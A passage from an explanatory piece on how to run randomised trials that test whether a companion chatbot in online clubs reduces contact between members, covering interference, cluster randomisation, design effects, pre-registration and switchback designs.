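Running the experiment inside one club would be cheaper, but it wouldn't cleanly compare members with and without the bot. The organiser could pick 20 of the 40 members at random, have Juno answer only them, and compare them with the rest a month later. The other 20 would still read Juno's messages and talk to the members it answers.

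Suppose each member used to write ten replies a month to other members. The 20 members Juno answers now write six each. The others write eight each because they have fewer conversations to join. Comparing the two groups gives a loss of two replies per member, although the 20 members Juno answers have each lost four.

The comparison can also overstate the benefit. Suppose Juno introduces its 20 members to one another, and they then talk among themselves instead of with the rest of the club. If its members gain three exchanges each and the others lose three each, the comparison shows a benefit of six, though the club as a whole has gained nothing.

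Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on what somebody else was assigned. Ordinary experiments assume there is none, an assumption that *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) traces to a 1958 work by Cox. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) describes an ideal experiment as a view of two parallel universes, one where everybody has the new feature and one where nobody does. If Mara has the feature and Tomas doesn't, any conversation between them contaminates both conditions.

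In LinkedIn's tests of its messaging features, members with a new feature sent messages to members without it, which skewed the results. Among 49 such experiments that changed how many pages people viewed, the standard analysis was off by about 16% on average, in either direction, according to *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019). The error could be larger in a club, where everyone shares one channel. The Code in Place experiment also assigned students individually within one course, so those with the chatbot could discuss it with those without it.

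### Assigning clubs instead of members

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups to have the bot or not. It works if members affect each other only within their own group, a condition called partial interference. Forty film clubs in different towns would probably meet this condition. Two clubs that share ten members would not, so they should count as one group.

A server with 50,000 members doesn't divide cleanly into separate groups. For networks like this, Ugander and colleagues proposed graph cluster randomisation. Software maps who is connected to whom, divides the map into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them, and randomly assigns each cluster to a test condition.

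Suppose Mara has ten contacts, and we want to see how she would behave if everyone had the bot. If a separate coin toss decides for each person, the chance that Mara and all ten contacts get it is 1 in 2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. If one coin toss decides for each cluster instead, the chance is one in two when they all belong to the same cluster and one in four when they are spread over two. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind that Facebook used for many experiments, including two with significant network effects.

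Researchers already randomize whole groups in short chat experiments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two trials that randomly assigned groups of four or five people to discuss AI in healthcare with or without a bot that introduced new arguments. The discussions lasted ten minutes, long enough for a bot to affect a conversation but too short for a group to become dependent on it.

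### How much information a thousand members give

Members of the same club tend to resemble each other. They share an organiser, a history and a town, and every exchange involves at least two of them. A second member of an active club therefore adds less information to a test than a member of another club would.

The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of all the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between groups. If every club had the same average, ρ would be 0. If all members of a club were identical and only clubs differed, it would be 1. For groups of m members, the design effect shows how many times more people a trial needs because it assigns groups:

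design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 clubs of 25 members and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The 1,000 members then provide as much information as about 455 unrelated people (1,000 / 2.2).

Suppose 60% of members normally have a reciprocated exchange each month. A trial with 455 independent people would usually detect a fall to about 47% but miss a fall to 55%. A trial with 1,000 would usually detect a fall to about 51%.

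Adding clubs helps more than adding members to the same clubs:

| Trial, with ρ = 0.05 | Members | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clubs of 25 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 40 clubs of 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |
| 80 clubs of 25 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 909 |

However large the 40 clubs become, they can never be worth more than 40 / 0.05 = 800 independent people.

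Nobody knows ρ for clubs with a companion. Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues report in *Consort 2010 statement*, a guide to reporting cluster trials, that it is often below 0.05 in medical trials. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a usual range of 0 to 0.20. At 0.20, the 1,000 members would provide only as much information as 172 independent people. ρ could easily be at the high end for a measure of contact between members, because one talkative member can draw half the club into a conversation. A host can estimate ρ from old chat logs before deciding how many clubs to recruit.

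### Three groups per condition

Suppose six clubs take part and three get Juno. There are 20 ways to choose the three. Even if Juno has no effect, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its clubs are the three liveliest, and a 1 in 20 chance that they are the three quietest. One of these two extremes would therefore occur by chance 10% of the time, so a test based only on the clubs' ranks can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

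| Clubs per condition | Ways to assign them | Chance of a perfect split if the bot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 2.9% |

This is why *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) gives four groups per condition as the minimum. Even with four, if a single club without Juno ranks just above the lowest club with it, the chance of a result at least that extreme rises to 5.7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

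The Thanksgiving experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues had 221 students but only three threads per condition. A school that tries a bot in three classes and compares them with three others also has too few groups, whether each class has 15 pupils or 150.

Treating every member as independent hides the problem because it counts six clubs as 150 separate people. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* examined 99 published cluster trials and found that 64 used analyses that risked too many false positives. The simplest safe method is to calculate one figure per club and compare the clubs.

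### Running the trial

A vendor, a school district or a federation of clubs could run a trial with 40 clubs like this:

1. Recruit the clubs and settle the terms with their members before anyone knows which clubs will get Juno. If people join afterwards, those who like bots may choose the clubs that have one. Hemming and Taljaard consider this kind of bias a more serious danger than contamination, because nobody can predict its direction.
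2. In weeks 1 to 4, count what members do in every club without the bot.
3. Divide the clubs into lively and quiet ones based on those weeks, and draw half of each at random to get Juno.
4. Launch Juno in those 20 clubs in week 5. Leave weeks 5 to 12 out of the main result.
5. In weeks 13 to 16, measure all 40 clubs.
6. Switch Juno off in weeks 17 to 20 and measure them again.
7. Keep it off in weeks 21 to 24, and record whether any change lasts and which clubs are still active. After that, every club can decide whether it wants Juno.

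With comparison clubs in the withdrawal test, nobody will mistake a quiet August for dependence on Juno.

The eight weeks allowed for the novelty to fade are a guess. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives the example of notifications, which users may answer eagerly at first and later ignore or turn off. It also describes measuring novelty by starting some groups earlier, waiting until their results settle, and then starting the rest. Ten clubs could get Juno in week 5 and another ten in week 13. If the newer ten are much livelier than the first ten in week 14, much of the early excitement was novelty. The main measurement would then have to wait until the newer clubs had settled too.

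### What to register beforehand

Before week 1, the people running the trial should put a dated plan on a public registry, so that a vendor can't publish only whichever measure rose. The plan should name one main measure, the weeks that count, the method of analysis and the result that would lead to each decision. The main measure could be the share of members who had a reciprocated exchange that Juno didn't prompt, with the film club's other measures as support.

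The plan also has to cover clubs that become inactive, which it might define as clubs where no two members write to each other for four weeks. Suppose four of the 20 clubs with Juno become inactive, and 66% of members in the other 16 have an exchange. One comparison club becomes inactive, and the figure in the other 19 is 60%. Leaving out the inactive clubs puts Juno six points ahead. If all the clubs are the same size, counting members of inactive clubs as having no exchanges gives 53% with Juno and 57% without it, which puts Juno four points behind.

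As in the Code in Place comparison, a club that removes Juno in week 9 should still be counted with the 20 clubs that got it. Likewise, everyone on a club's list at the end of week 4 should stay in the count, even if they leave because of the bot.

Hemming and Taljaard point out that a trial can estimate the effect on a typical group or on a typical person, and the two may differ. Suppose 19 clubs of 15 members each gain five percentage points, and one club of 300 loses 15. The average club gains four points, but the average member loses about five. A host with a small club probably wants the first figure, but a platform that might add the bot everywhere should also look at the second.

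### Keeping, changing or removing the bot

The decision depends on how clubs with Juno compare with the others, both while it is running and while it is off. For the film clubs, the rule could be:

| | Level with the other clubs while Juno is off | Lower while Juno is off |
|---|---|---|
| **Level or higher while Juno is on** | Keep it, if members want it | Change it: give it less to do |
| **Lower while Juno is on** | Change it: make it wait longer before replying | Remove it |

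In the top right, the clubs function well only with Juno's help, so members need to take back some of its work. In the bottom left, Juno replaces contact between members while it is there, but the clubs recover when it leaves. In the bottom right, the clubs do worse with Juno and haven't recovered a month later, so there is little reason to keep it.

"Level" and "lower" need definitions too. The clubs could count as level if the 95% confidence interval excludes any fall of ten points or more, and as lower if the interval includes such a fall and lies entirely below zero. Any other result leaves the question open, and the trial needs more clubs. With 40 clubs of 25 and a ρ of 0.05, the interval would extend about nine points either way, though adjusting for the first four weeks could narrow it. "No significant difference" is not enough to keep Juno, because a small trial would produce that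 result for almost any bot.

Members should help choose the ten-point limit. A film discussion club might accept a loss of five points for a very good quiz, while a support group might not accept any loss.

### Alternating periods in one club

Most hosts have one group, which they can compare with itself by alternating periods with and without the bot. This design is called a switchback experiment. Ride-hailing companies use switchbacks to test prices on a whole city because drivers affect one another. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) randomly decide whether each period gets the treatment.

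The film club's organiser could write "on" on four slips of paper and "off" on another four, then draw one slip for each of eight four-week periods. There are 70 possible orders. Afterwards, the organiser calculates the difference in members' reply rate between "on" and "off" periods, then recalculates it as if each of the other 69 orders had been used. If Juno made no difference, the chance that the real order gives the largest difference in either direction is at most 2 in 70, as with eight clubs. Thousands of messages don't change this, because the organiser has made only eight random assignments.

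The main weakness is carry-over, where one period affects the next. In an earlier example, members of Club A answered 40% of posts while Juno was on, 42% in the first two weeks without it and 58% in the two weeks after that. If the organiser switched Juno on and off every fortnight, and the answer rate fell back to 40% as soon as it returned, the organiser would measure a difference of only two points. With four-week periods, the organiser could discard the first two weeks after each switch and measure the full 18-point difference.

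Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, call these discarded stretches burn-in periods. In their model, when effects carry over, halving the error of a standard switchback takes about eight times as much data. With burn-in periods, it takes slightly more than four times as much, close to the figure for an experiment without carry-over.

But their model requires effects to fade. In Club B, members used to answer 60% of posts and now answer about 42%, whether Juno is on or off. A switchback would show almost no difference between the on and off periods, and the organiser might conclude that Juno was harmless when the club had become dependent on it. Hemming and Taljaard advise against switching groups back and forth where carry-over is a risk. To check for dependence, a host with one club has to rely on a long withdrawal test, which can't rule out other causes.

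A switchback is more useful for comparing two settings, such as replying at once and replying after a day, if members adjust to each within a week or two. Juno also stays in the club throughout, which matters if anyone confides in it. The organiser shouldn't announce the order, because Mara might save her questions for the weeks when Juno answers quickly. The result would apply only to that club in those months. Hu and Wager point out that an experiment run in December doesn't show what would happen in July.

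An organiser who wants to know whether Juno makes clubs dependent would do better to recruit seven other clubs for a trial than to alternate periods with and without Juno in one club. Comparing four clubs with Juno to four without would detect only large effects, but it could show a lasting loss that alternating periods would hide.
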